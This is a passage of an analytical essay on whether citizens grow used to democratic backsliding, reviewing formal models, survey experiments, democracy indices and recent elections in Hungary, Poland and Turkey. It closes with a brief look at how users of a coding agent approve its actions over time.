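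If the explanation is right, officials should resist less when a government begins with technical changes to court procedure than when it begins by openly defying a minor ruling, even if it ends up controlling the courts either way. The prediction applies to officials because they carry out the steps and have to excuse them to themselves. Voters mostly watch others take the steps, and the penny-jar experiments no longer give any reason to expect voters to be more lenient when the steps are small.

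## How a leader's sequence of steps affects voters' standards

Political scientists have proposed two accounts of how the order of a leader's steps could affect voters' reactions. In one, a leader who wants to weaken democracy begins mildly, so that voters can't tell what he intends. In the other, he begins with a severe challenge to democracy and then backs away from it, so that voters are relieved that he went no further.

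### Starting mildly to hide intentions

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model voters who oppose authoritarian rule but don't know whether their leader does. The leader proposes a reform that would give him more power, such as new rules for appointing judges. An "ideologue" wants the power only to carry out his policies, while a "closet autocrat" also wants power for its own sake. After seeing the reform, voters must decide whether to replace the leader without knowing which type he is. The Stanford Daily's *'Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,' professor says* (2021) reports a talk in which Nalepa named Poland as a country where voters may face this uncertainty.

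Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a simplified version of the model that is short enough to work through. The reform has a size ρ between 0 and 1. Both kinds of leader want to change policy as much as they can, so a reform of size ρ moves policy from 0 to ρ. Voters want policy to move only as far as β. They lose (ρ − β)² because policy misses that point, and another ρ² if the leader turns out to be a closet autocrat, which they think has probability α. If they replace him, policy returns to 0 and they lose β². They therefore keep him as long as

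(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

Suppose β is 0.4 and voters see a one-in-four chance that the leader is a closet autocrat rather than an ideologue. They will accept any reform up to 0.64. If both kinds of leader would propose exactly 0.64, voters can't infer from the size of the reform which kind he is. If he is an ideologue, they lose about 0.06, less than the 0.16 they would have lost by replacing him. If he is a closet autocrat, they lose about 0.47 and regret keeping him.

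Voters can sometimes set a limit on reform that separates closet autocrats from ideologues. But Grillo and colleagues point out that this limit also stops an honest leader from adopting the policy voters want.

In this model, voters remember the past and keep the same standards throughout. They would remove the autocrat if they could recognize him, but a mild first step works because it gives them only weak evidence about what he will do next. A slow decline can therefore happen without any shift in people's baselines.

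Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports their model. In a related American study, the working paper *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Clayton (2022) tested whether people recognize a step that prepares the way for a later seizure of power. The participants were 2,914 adults, nearly all Democrats or Republicans. Some read that another state's legislature had passed a measure letting it accept or reject election results. Others also read that the party that passed the measure then lost its majority, claimed fraud with very little evidence, and voted to reject the result. A control group read about an action that did not threaten democracy.

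Among people who read only about the preparatory measure, 65% saw it as a threat to democracy, compared with 75% of those who also read about the power grab. About 45% supported the measure, while about a third supported what the party did in the longer story. The early step alarmed people less, but most still recognized the danger. The 65% may overstate how many did, because 44% of the control group also saw a threat in a harmless action.

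In a second experiment, Clayton found that people were less alarmed by the preparatory measure when a politician said it would strengthen democracy.

If uncertainty protects the leader, voters need to know where such steps can lead. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Educating Citizens about Democratic Backsliding Increase Engagement with Democracy?* reports that Clayton's team generally made people more aware of threats by telling them how backsliding can unfold, but struggled to hold users' attention on social media.

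Experts may not give voters a clear warning. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that people who work to defend democracy may disagree about whether a legal-looking step is a threat at all. Voters may also doubt the experts. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which citizens who hear of a controversy must still decide whether it gives them enough reason to act.

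### Starting severely and then retreating

In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato explain how a leader could become more popular by threatening democracy and then holding back. In their explanation, a citizen judges the leader against a reference point, the outcome she expects. She feels relief and thinks more highly of him if the actual outcome is better, and feels disappointment and thinks less of him if it is worse.

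In the model, the leader first decides whether to challenge democratic norms (*c* = 1) or respect them (*c* = 0). If he challenges them, he then decides how far to go (*d*). Full escalation is *d* = 1. A retreat is the lowest value of *d* available to him, which is above zero because some damage remains even when he backs down. Stronger courts and legislatures lower that minimum.

A citizen's material payoff is

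u = θ(1 + cd) − cd.

Here θ is how much she likes the direction of the leader's policies, and is negative if she dislikes it. A challenge lets him push those policies further, so θ is multiplied by (1 + cd). The last term, −cd, is the harm to democracy, which everyone in the model dislikes equally. Anyone with θ below 1 loses overall from a challenge, and the model assumes most citizens do.

Her total payoff adds the relief or disappointment:

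v = u + η(u − reference point).

The number η measures how much these feelings count. The voter forms her reference point after she sees whether the leader has challenged democracy but before she sees how far he will go. She supports him if *v* is at least 0.

In this example, a citizen mildly dislikes the leader's policies (θ = −0.1), and η = 1. A retreat means d = 0.2 and escalation means d = 1. For simplicity, she thinks the two are equally likely after a challenge.

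| What the leader does | Material payoff *u* | Reference point | Total payoff *v* | Does she support him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects democratic norms | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | No |
| Challenges, then retreats | −0.32 | −0.76 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Challenges, then escalates | −1.20 | −0.76 | −1.64 | No |

If the leader respects democratic norms, nothing surprises the voter, and she withholds her support because she dislikes his policies. If he challenges those norms, she expects −0.76, the average of −0.32 and −1.20. When he then retreats, the outcome is −0.32, which is 0.44 better than she expected. Her relief outweighs the −0.32, so she supports him even though he has left her worse off than if he had done nothing.

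If she had kept comparing the outcome with conditions before the challenge, her reference point would have stayed at −0.10 and *v* would have been −0.54, so she would have opposed the leader more firmly than at the start. She still remembers those conditions, but he has given her something worse to compare the present with. He needed only one threat to do this, so the manipulation could work much faster than the loss of memory in a fishing village.

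In this example, the leader wins over everyone with θ between −0.25 and 0 by retreating. If citizens' views are spread evenly from −2.5 to 2.5, his support rises from 50% to 55%.

Whether the leader gains support depends on how far he retreats. With *d* = 0.3 instead of 0.2, the citizen in the example would have a total payoff of −0.045 and would not support him, although people who dislike his policies only slightly still would. With η = 1 and equal odds, he gains support overall only if he retreats to a *d* below one third. The main version of the model also requires the lowest *d* to be above 0.25 when η is 1, so the example with 0.2 falls just outside it. Grillo and Prato treat such cases separately and find that they strengthen the main result.

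### When a retreat gains nothing

The strategy fails if people care little about whether the outcome beats their expectations. With equal odds, the citizen in the example changes her mind only if η is at least 0.73. More generally, Grillo and Prato show that no leader will challenge democracy and then retreat if η is below δ/(2 − δ), where δ is the lowest *d* available. This limit is about 0.11 when δ = 0.2. Below the limit, relief can't make up for the harm, so leaders challenge democracy only if they want radical change enough to accept the loss of support, and those leaders escalate fully.

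Bluffing also fails if nobody believes the threat. If the citizen were certain that the leader would back down, she would expect −0.32, get −0.32 and feel no relief. She supports him after a retreat only if she had thought the chance of escalation was at least 36%. In the model, citizens' expectations are correct on average, so a leader can gain from bluffing only because other leaders would really have escalated.

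This is why voters' uncertainty about a leader's aims helps him here too. The less voters know, the more leaders find it worthwhile to challenge democratic norms and then retreat. If uncertainty is great enough and voters' relief at a retreat matters enough, even some leaders who would rather respect the norms will challenge them to gain popularity. Strong parties and independent news media can reduce this uncertainty by making a leader's aims easier to predict.

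The strategy also works only if citizens have time between the threat and the retreat to fear the worst. The leader could not lower their expectations if they had fixed them before he did anything, and the outcome could not surprise them if they formed their expectations only after seeing it.

Stronger courts reduce the damage left after a leader retreats, so citizens are better off and feel more relief. As an unexpected result, a leader may challenge democracy more often when courts are strong, though he is less likely to escalate fully.

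Grillo and Prato also consider desensitization, in which an early challenge weakens people's emotional reaction to later ones. They argue that it can't explain why leaders retreat, since a leader whose public has stopped reacting has more reason to continue. Their own evidence comes mainly from opinion polls, such as those showing Boris Johnson's approval recovering after he accepted a court ruling against his suspension of Parliament. This fits their account, but approval can recover for many other reasons.

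### An experiment that varied the order

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, directly compared different orders of steps in a preregistered experiment with 4,234 American adults. Each participant read about a hypothetical governor of their own state who shared their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. The governor also belonged to their party, or to a randomly chosen party if they were independent. Participants therefore had political reasons to keep him in office.

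The governor then took six actions, three months apart in the story. In three of the four groups, all six undermined democracy. From least to most harmful, according to the average ratings in an earlier survey of 1,568 people, they were:

1. barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan groups that help run elections
2. supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates
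3. banning rallies in the state capital by the other party's extremists
4. ruling by executive order when the other party's legislators did not pass the laws he wanted
5. signing a redistricting plan that gave his party extra seats although its poll numbers had fallen
6. proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission so that his party would have more control over elections

One group read the acts in rising order of severity and another in falling order. A third read them in an irregular order, starting with the fourth act on the list and ending with the first. The remaining group read about six actions that were controversial but did not violate democratic principles, such as vetoing a bill or serving constituents badly.

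After each action, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election. Yeung recorded the first time each person said yes and compared the groups with a statistical model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^β.

Here h₀(t) is the chance that someone who has not yet voted to recall the merely controversial governor does so in period *t*, and β measures how much a given order of undemocratic acts changes that chance. For the rising order, β was 0.315, which means the chance was about 37% higher (e^0.315 ≈ 1.37).

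| Order of the governor's acts | Chance of a first recall vote in any period, compared with the controversial governor | Never voted for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rising severity | 37% higher | 18–19% |
| Falling severity | 81% higher | 18–19% |
| Irregular | 43% higher | 18–19% |
| Controversial but democratic | — | 40% |

Falling severity was clearly the worst order for the governor. In any period, participants were 32% more likely to turn against him under falling severity than under rising severity. The small difference between the rising and irregular orders was not statistically significant, although Yeung had filed a prediction before the experiment that rising severity would work best for the governor.

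The percentages in the table are averages, so they don't show how the difference between the groups changed over time. The statistical model assumes that each order multiplies the chance of recall by the same amount in every period, and the data did not fit that assumption well. The raw figures are easier to interpret. After the first act, 30% of participants in the rising group had voted for recall, compared with 52% in the falling group. After the second, the figures were 46% and about 68%. By the sixth, both groups were at just over 80%.

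### Delay without acceptance

Starting mildly delayed the governor's loss of support. In the falling group, more than half had turned against him after one act. In the rising group, that did not happen until at least the third act, six months later in the story.

A delay like this could decide whether a real leader stays in office. The hypothetical governor's early acts did not make a recall any harder, but a real governor might use six months to take control of the election commission. By the time voters decided to remove him, they might no longer have a fair election in which to do it.

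But the delay did not lead people to accept the governor's behavior. Almost the same share of the rising and falling groups never voted for recall. If people had got used to his behavior as it gradually worsened, a larger share of the rising group should have kept him to the end.

Participants also did not judge each act only against the one before it. Someone who did that would see every later act in the falling order as an improvement. Yet of the 497 people who had let the most severe act pass, 164 (33%) voted for recall after the second act, which most people consider less harmful. Some of them may have personally thought it worse, since people ranked the acts differently, but a third is a large share to explain that way.

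Yeung suggests that some people may add up a leader's acts and object once the total passes a limit. An order that begins with the worst acts would reach that limit sooner, but all three orders would reach the same total by the end, which matches the convergence. In the moving-baseline model, these participants behaved as if *a* were close to zero, because they kept comparing the governor with the standard they had at the start.

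They may also have been learning about his intentions, as in the account by Chiopris and colleagues. A single act could be a mistake or an ordinary political fight, but a second one makes an innocent explanation less likely. The wording of the acts also fits this account, because the description of the most severe act included its motive, more party control over elections, whereas a ban on private money for election offices could have an innocent purpose. People may have reacted faster to the severe act partly because it left less doubt about what he wanted.

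The irregular order is harder to explain. It opened with a more serious act than the rising order did, so participants should have turned against the governor noticeably sooner. The estimated difference was slightly in that direction, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These results are evidence against starting severely as a way to survive, but they don't test Grillo and Prato's model well. In the model, the leader threatens something and then partly backs down, whereas the governor in the falling group kept committing new violations, each somewhat milder than the last, without backing down from any of them.

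Yeung's outcome measure also left little room for relief. The model predicts that a leader loses support right after a challenge and regains it after retreating. In the experiment, anyone who voted for recall after the first act counted as turning against the governor in that period, even if they would have kept him later. A real recall held right after the challenge would remove him before anyone could feel relieved. A leader whose next election is two years away has more time to win people back.

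### Six acts in one sitting

The six acts in the story spanned more than a year, but participants read about them all in a single survey. They could still remember the first act when they reached the last, and no ordinary news came in between. Americans' sense of normal weather seems to depend on what they experienced two to eight years earlier, so a few minutes is far too short to test a similar shift in political standards. The experiment shows that people can keep track of a series of violations when someone lists them in order, but not whether they would do so over several years.

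The governor also never defended himself. Yeung left out justifications so they wouldn't affect the comparison between the orders, but a real leader would offer them, and Clayton's second experiment suggests that they would lower people's alarm. They might help most with mild acts, because innocent explanations for those are easier to believe. If so, the advantage of starting mildly would be larger outside the experiment than in it.

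Voting for recall was also very easy. Even in the group whose governor had done nothing undemocratic, 60% voted at some point to remove a politician who agreed with them on policy. After the mildest act, 30% of the governor's own supporters voted to remove him. In a state split evenly between the parties, that would put 65% of voters in favor of removal if everyone in the other party also wanted him out. Recalls of real governors rarely succeed, so the experiment probably overstates how readily people would act. The comparison between the orders is more reliable than the totals, because objecting was equally easy in every group.

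The acts were also close together in severity. On a scale from 0 to 100, people had rated the mildest at 50 on average and the worst at 68. The governor in the rising group therefore started with an act that many people already considered fairly harmful. A leader who began with a change almost nobody objected to might gain more time than he did.

*Does elite rhetoric undermine democratic norms* reports an experiment on repeated exposure to Donald Trump's attacks on the integrity of elections, which questioned the same people in several waves. The attacks reduced his supporters' trust in elections, but the researchers found no sign that people reacted less emotionally to violations of democratic norms or came to see such behavior as more common among past leaders. This is evidence against rapid desensitization, but the experiment dealt with statements, and people may react differently to changes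 in the law. Americans had also been hearing Trump's rhetoric for years, so some may have adjusted before the first wave.

A better test would follow people for a year or more. Researchers could send one group ordinary political news mixed with stories about a governor whose acts slowly became worse, and send a second group only the ordinary news. Both groups would then read about the same serious violation by a different governor. If the first group rated that violation as less harmful than the second group did, their standards would have moved. Using a different governor would help separate a change in standards from a change in their opinion of the first governor.

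## Whether getting used to it explains public acquiescence to democratic backsliding

If voters get used to democratic backsliding, three patterns should appear. Public ratings of democracy should drop and then recover while independent ratings stay low. People who came of age after the decline began should be less alarmed than people who remember what came before. When a government repeats an act that once caused an outcry, the outcry should be smaller.

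But voters can also stay quiet without having adapted. They may object to what the government does and still prefer it to the opposition. They may not know what the country's leader intends. They may oppose him and keep it to themselves, or vote against him in elections so unfair that he stays in office anyway.

| Explanation | What surveys should show | What should happen when a government repeats an act |
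|---|---|---|
| Acclimatization | Public ratings recover while independent ratings stay low; later cohorts are less alarmed | People react less each time |
| Partisan trade-off | Ratings depend on which party governs or expects to | The reaction depends on which party gains |
| Uncertainty about aims | People disagree about what the leader intends | People react more as his aims become clear |
| Hidden opposition | People criticize more when nobody can identify them | Little visible reaction, then perhaps a sudden outburst |
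| Tilted elections | Open discontent without a change of government | People react as before, with less effect |

### Tolerating what one still dislikes

The best-known evidence for a partisan trade-off comes from experiments in which people choose between two candidates, one of whom has done something undemocratic. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found in a 2020 study, quoted by Yeung, that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. The fraction was smaller among strong partisans and when the candidates' platforms were far apart.

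A model of Svolik's, which Grillo and colleagues summarize, shows how this can happen among voters who all value fair elections. Suppose that the incumbent offers a policy at 0.5 on a left–right scale and the challenger offers one at −0.5. A voter whose ideal policy is β loses the squared distance between β and the policy she gets. If the incumbent manipulates elections to a degree ρ, between 0 and 1, she also loses ρ² by supporting him. She therefore keeps him if

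(0.5 + β)² − (0.5 − β)² ≥ ρ², which simplifies to 2β ≥ ρ².

With ρ = 0.6, a voter at 0.1 abandons the incumbent because she gains 0.2 from his policy and loses 0.36 from his manipulation. A voter at 0.5 or beyond will tolerate any amount of manipulation. Both voters dislike manipulation equally, and neither has got used to it. A more polarized electorate has more voters who will tolerate any amount of it.

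Later experiments suggest that partisans often recognize what they are tolerating. Yeung describes work by Frederiksen (2024), who found that people could tell when a candidate from their own side had behaved undemocratically, but that this often didn't change their vote. Other experiments have found that party loyalty also biases people's judgment of whether an act is undemocratic. In both cases, people tolerated a violation the first time they read about it, so they didn't need years of exposure to that politician's behavior.

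People can remain unsure of a leader's aims for a long time if he works through parliament. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, compare 15 countries and call this route "legislative capture". A disciplined majority passes the changes as ordinary laws, sometimes in omnibus bills that mix harmful measures with harmless or popular ones. The opposition keeps its seats. The government says the real danger is something else, such as immigration or oligarchs, and that it needs more power to deal with it. Riedl and colleagues think the threat to democracy becomes easier to see once laws openly suppress rights or shield the government from oversight. If so, people should object more over time, whereas acclimatization predicts they will object less.

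People may also misrepresent their wishes in public because of social or political pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. This can make a public look far more contented than it is. For example, ten townspeople might all oppose their mayor. The boldest will protest alone, the next will join if one other person is protesting, the next if two are, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. But if the second-boldest person needs to see two others protesting before she joins, only the boldest protests, although no one's opinion of the mayor has changed.

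Finally, people may act on their discontent and fail to remove the leader. In a model by Luo and Przeworski, also summarized by Grillo and colleagues, a leader whom voters have rejected stays in office anyway with probability φ. φ can rise each time he tilts the rules, and it never falls. If φ has reached 0.6, voters who reject him at every election will need two and a half elections on average to remove him, or about ten years if elections are four years apart. Unpopular leaders in this model have a strong reason to tilt the rules, since they have no other way to stay in office. Relatively popular leaders can also tilt the rules, because voters expect any replacement to be worse.

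### Whether the decline is real

Papworth and colleagues' test requires independent evidence that conditions got worse. For democracy, most of that evidence comes from expert opinion, and political scientists disagree about how much to trust it.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked for a global decline in indicators that take little judgment to score, and found hardly any. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but the number of journalists killed has fallen.

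The decline is clearer in indices that rely on expert judgment, such as those of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Sweden. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some experts being harsher than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng suspect that heavy news coverage of backsliding has made experts harsher. If so, the experts' standards would have shifted, and a public whose ratings held steady would be right. Little and Meng also consider another explanation, that leaders have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators don't catch.

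Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether pessimism about the world makes experts more pessimistic about the countries they rate. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who took part in that year's ratings, and asked half of them about global trends first. On a scale from 0 (democracy in their own country had declined substantially) to 1 (improved substantially), these experts averaged 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, although the global question did make experts significantly more pessimistic about the quality of restaurants.

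This is only a weak test of whether standards have drifted. Of the experts surveyed, 88% already believed that democracy had declined worldwide, so reminding them of it gave them no new information, and thinking about the decline for a few seconds is very different from reading headlines about it for ten years. Marquardt and colleagues also work with V-Dem data, although Little and Meng commented on the study's design. More reassuringly, the scores experts had given their countries were more closely related to their views of local trends than to their views of global ones.

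*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) falls between the two positions. It uses observable indicators to predict what the indices should show, and finds that backsliding began later and was milder than some indices suggest, with at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy.

The dispute is mostly about that global average. Little and Meng accept that backsliding has occurred in Hungary and Venezuela, and in a reply to other scholars, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they write that everyone in the debate agrees it is happening in at least some countries. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, which is also skeptical of a global decline, names Hungary, India and Poland as countries that backslid. In those countries it makes sense to ask whether people got used to a real change.

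The United States is a harder case. According to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026), V-Dem gave the country 0.57 out of 1 for 2025, its lowest score since 1965. Freedom House gave it 81 out of 100, down from above 90 a decade earlier, and the Economist Intelligence Unit gave it a record low of 7.65 out of 10. The three indices agree, but all depend heavily on expert judgment, and experts who read the same news could make the same mistake.

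### Whether people rally to democracy when it weakens

In 2020 the political scientist Christopher Claassen reported the opposite of acclimatization. Using surveys from more than a hundred countries over as long as 30 years, he found that public support for democracy works like a thermostat. When democracy weakens, people want more of it, and when it grows stronger, they want less. Leaving out some terms, his model is

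change in support = β₁ × (change in democracy) + β₂ × (last year's level of democracy).

If support for democracy works like a thermostat, β₁ must be negative, whereas the older theory that people learn to value democracy by living in one requires β₂ to be positive. *In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen, 2023) corrected errors that other researchers had found in the data, and β₁ hardly changed, moving from −0.058 to −0.061 with a standard error of 0.024. Even taken at face value, the effect is small. If democracy falls by one standard deviation, support for it immediately rises by about 0.06 standard deviations.

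Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), who had found the errors, showed in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* that the result still depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. One choice is how favorable an answer must be to count as support for democracy. Another is what to do with people who don't answer. Claassen counted them as unsupportive, but a researcher could also count them as supportive or leave them out. Hu and colleagues also tried a rule that varies by country, counting people who don't answer as secret opponents of democracy in a democracy and as secret supporters of it in an autocracy, where people may fear reprisals.

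Hu and colleagues simulated an increase in democracy under 16 combinations of two choices, each with four options. None showed a statistically significant fall in support, and 11 showed a significant rise within three decades.

Claassen's finding would have been strong evidence against acclimatization, but it is too fragile to count for much. The reanalysis may even favor a slow form of acclimatization. Those 11 results imply that support would gradually weaken over the decades after a decline in democracy, as new generations grew up with less of it. But this depends on the model's assumption that falls in democracy have the opposite effect of rises, and Hu and colleagues did not test declines separately. Their rule about fear is also an assumption, so it doesn't show how many people hide their views.

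Someone can also strongly support democracy in principle without being alarmed about its condition, because he may see nothing wrong with his government.

### American ratings since 2017

Direct evidence about alarm comes from Bright Line Watch, which since 2017 has asked American political scientists and the public to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. Its July 2026 survey covered 568 experts and 2,750 members of the public. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports that the experts' average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 by July 2026.

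The public's average rating did not recover. It was 52 in July 2026, about the same as in the spring and close to the lowest points under the previous two administrations, 54 in January 2018 and 53 in February 2021. Acclimatization would produce the opposite pattern, with the public relaxing and the experts staying worried. The ratings alone can't show whether conditions improved a little and the public missed it, or whether the experts got used to things.

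Ordinary Americans were also no less alarmed than the experts when Bright Line Watch asked them to choose a description of their political system. Among the public, 48% said that elections were unfair and tilted or that voters could no longer remove those in power, compared with 42% of the experts.

The public average hides opposite movements in the two parties' ratings during 2026. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reports that Democrats rated American democracy 43.6 and Republicans 58.5 in September 2025. The ratings were 45 and 64 in February and March 2026. By July, the Democrats' rating had risen to 50 and the Republicans' had fallen to 59. Because Republicans were living under the same government, their falling ratings make it harder to attribute the Democrats' rise to acclimatization. Confidence that votes nationwide would be counted correctly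 also rose among Democrats, from 55% to 66%, and fell among Republicans, from 70% to 58%. Bright Line Watch suggests that one reason for these shifts may be the growing likelihood that Democrats would win back Congress.

The survey also tracks opinion of a repeated act, the early redrawing of electoral districts to benefit one party. American states normally redraw their districts once every ten years. In 2025 Texas Republicans drew a new map early to gain seats, California Democrats responded with their own, and many other states then did the same or debated it. Public approval of the practice fell from 30% in September 2025 to 20% in July 2026, and from 52% to 34% among Republicans. If repetition had made the practice seem normal, approval should have risen.

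Republicans may have liked the practice less once Democrats were using it too, which would fit a partisan trade-off. Approval also does not measure how remarkable people find the practice. As with unusual heat, Americans could keep disliking new maps while commenting much less on the tenth than on the first. Counting comments after each map would show whether they did.

Bright Line Watch came closest to testing directly for a shifted baseline. In July 2026 it asked people to rate past years, then compared their answers with the ratings other samples had given during those years.

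| Year | Democrats at the time | Democrats looking back | Republicans at the time | Republicans looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 56 | 63 | — | — |
| 2019 | 54 | 59 | — | — |
| 2020 | 52 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| 2024 | 62 | 52 | 56 | 59 |

Democrats' memory of 2024 looks like personal amnesia. Their rating has dropped 12 points from the 62 they gave at the time to 50 now, but they remember 2024 as only 2 points higher than today. However, Bright Line Watch links this lower memory of 2024 to Donald Trump's successful campaign that year. Republicans show a similar effect. They now rate 2020, when they lost the presidency, below 2024, when they won it, although they rated 2020 higher at the time.

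Election results can't so easily explain why Democrats now rate 2017 and 2019 higher than they did at the time. They may be nostalgic, or seeing something worse may have lowered their standards, so that they would now rate the same conditions five to seven points higher. If their standards have fallen, the 50 they gave in July 2026 would have been about 44 by their earlier standard. The comparison is rough, because each survey used a new sample and some people have changed parties since 2017.

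### Poland and Turkey

If voters gradually stop minding democratic backsliding, the government responsible should become harder to defeat the longer it lasts. In Poland, the nationalist party Law and Justice took power in 2015, and its ally Andrzej Duda won re-election as president in 2020. Yeung notes that voters removed the party from government three years later, in an election with record turnout.

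The order of these events fits uncertainty better than acclimatization, because by the later election Poles had had three more years to see what the party wanted. But the order doesn't prove that they were voting to defend democracy. Some may have cared more about prices or abortion than about the courts, and a presidential election offers a different choice from a parliamentary one.

In Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party has governed since 2002, election results went back and forth. The opposition narrowly won the Istanbul mayor's office in March 2019, the election authorities annulled the result, and the opposition won the rerun by a much wider margin. Voters noticed the abrupt step of annulling an election, even after 17 years of the party's rule. Erdoğan kept the presidency in 2023, and the opposition did well again in the 2024 local elections.

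If people had stopped minding by 2023, they would have had to start minding again within a year. More probably, many minded throughout, but the national election was harder to win or offered a choice they liked less. Riedl and colleagues describe both obstacles. The government had made elections unfair in its own favor, and it had built its support on the division between secular and religious Turks, and partly on that between Turks and Kurds. A religious voter who disliked Erdoğan's methods might have disliked a secular president more, but had less at stake when voting for a mayor.

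Venezuela is a clearer case of people who opposed their government but could not remove it. Unofficial results of the 2024 presidential election showed the opposition beating Nicolás Maduro by a wide margin, but he rejected the outcome and stayed in power. His remaining in office is therefore poor evidence that Venezuelans acquiesced.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

Hungarians had sixteen years to get used to Viktor Orbán, who returned to power in 2010 and built what Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) calls a semi-authoritarian state. They voted him out on April 12, 2026, in favor of Tisza, a center-right party led by Péter Magyar, a former supporter of Orbán's party, Fidesz. Orbán conceded that evening. With almost 99% of votes counted, Xinhua's *Hungary's Tisza party wins parliamentary elections, defeating Orban's ruling coalition* (2026) reported that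 Tisza had won 138 of the 199 seats. A later briefing by the advocacy group D-Hub, *Breaking the Spell* (2026), lists 141 seats for Tisza and 52 for Fidesz, on 55.3% and 36.7% of the vote.

Turnout was about 79%, a record and roughly nine points higher than in 2022. D-Hub says Magyar's coalition included former non-voters and disillusioned Fidesz supporters as well as people who had always opposed Orbán. Some of those non-voters may have resembled the angry skipper in the fishing town.

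Young people also behaved differently from what acclimatization predicts. A 25-year-old Hungarian was nine when Orbán took over and has no adult memory of any other government. Yet young voters in particular drove the high turnout, according to a Le Monde report relayed by Digi24's *Tisza, partidul lui Peter Magyar, obține majoritatea calificată în Parlament*. The report doesn't cover how they voted. If most of them wanted change, they may have been comparing Hungary with other EU countries, a baseline that doesn't depend on memory.

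The electoral system had helped keep Orbán in power, but it could help whichever party came first. In 2022 Fidesz won 135 seats, or 68% of parliament, with 54% of the vote. In 2026 Tisza won 71% of the seats with 55% of the vote. According to Keystone-SDA, a two-thirds majority lets the new government change the constitution and replace officials Orbán appointed. The Constitutional Court could have blocked the government's reforms if Tisza had won a smaller majority.

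Svolik's model suggests why so many people who had tolerated Orbán might leave him at once without any change in their standards. If a voter's ideal policy is at 0.6, the incumbent is at 0.5 and the challenger is at −0.5, the incumbent's policy is worth 1.2 more to her than the challenger's, and she will tolerate any amount of manipulation. If a new challenger appears at 0.3, that advantage shrinks to 0.08, and she will abandon the incumbent once manipulation, ρ, passes about 0.28. Magyar's politics were much closer to those of Fidesz voters than a left-wing party's would have been. Before the election, Riedl and colleagues suggested that oppositions may need new leaders because backsliding governments justify themselves by attacking the record of earlier governments.

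It is less clear why Hungarians voted as they did. Xinhua reports that Tisza campaigned against corruption and for restoring the rule of law, while D-Hub stresses that Magyar stayed focused on bread-and-butter issues. A voter could have grown fully used to a captured court and still voted against Orbán over the cost of living. The result shows that Hungarians had not come to accept the government after sixteen years, but it is weaker evidence about whether they had come to accept what it did to democracy.

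### How much acclimatization can explain

Getting used to democratic backsliding is probably a minor reason that adults who live through it acquiesce. In the American data, it might explain why Democrats now rate 2017 and 2019 five to seven points more favorably than they used to, but the gap between the parties reached 19 points in early 2026. Approval of a repeated act fell, and record numbers of voters turned out to remove governments that had been in power for eight years in Poland and sixteen in Hungary. Partisan trade-offs and elections tilted in the government's favor can explain most of the delay before those defeats.

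Getting used to backsliding may matter more for changes that few people notice, such as a new rule for appointing judges, and over periods longer than sixteen years. There is little evidence for or against either possibility. These countries are also not a representative sample, because their oppositions could still win important elections. If people somewhere have grown so used to autocratic rule that no strong opposition forms, no dramatic election would draw attention to their country.

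Researchers could test whether standards have moved by asking people every year to rate the same written description of an imaginary country. Bright Line Watch has already asked experts to rate hypothetical countries, and they gave an illiberal democracy 47 and a strong democracy 93. Suppose the public rated the illiberal democracy at 47 in the first year and 54 ten years later, but rated its own country at 52 both times. Because the description stayed the same, the public's standard must have fallen, and its own country would have declined by about seven points despite the unchanged rating.

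The same surveys could test the rival explanations. Researchers could randomly vary which party commits a violation, ask people what they think the leader will do next, and ask whether the opposition could win an election and take office. To detect hidden opposition, they could give half the participants a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "I want the government to lose". Each person would report only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who want the government to lose, without anyone having to admit it. The surveys would need to start before the decline, follow the same people for years, and add new eighteen-year-olds each year.

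## Whether scrutiny is falling as people hand work to AI systems

People who use AI systems at work voluntarily give up some control, usually to save time, whereas a government that weakens democracy takes control from its citizens. Software logs what these users approve, so researchers can see whether they check less as they get used to the systems.

Less checking doesn't always mean a lower standard. A programmer's standard has fallen if he accepts code he would once have rejected and has no new reason to trust it. If the AI system now makes fewer mistakes, he may be right to check less. He may also keep his old standard but apply it at a different point in the work, or be too tired to apply it.

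### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In early 2026 the agent asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

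Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the product.

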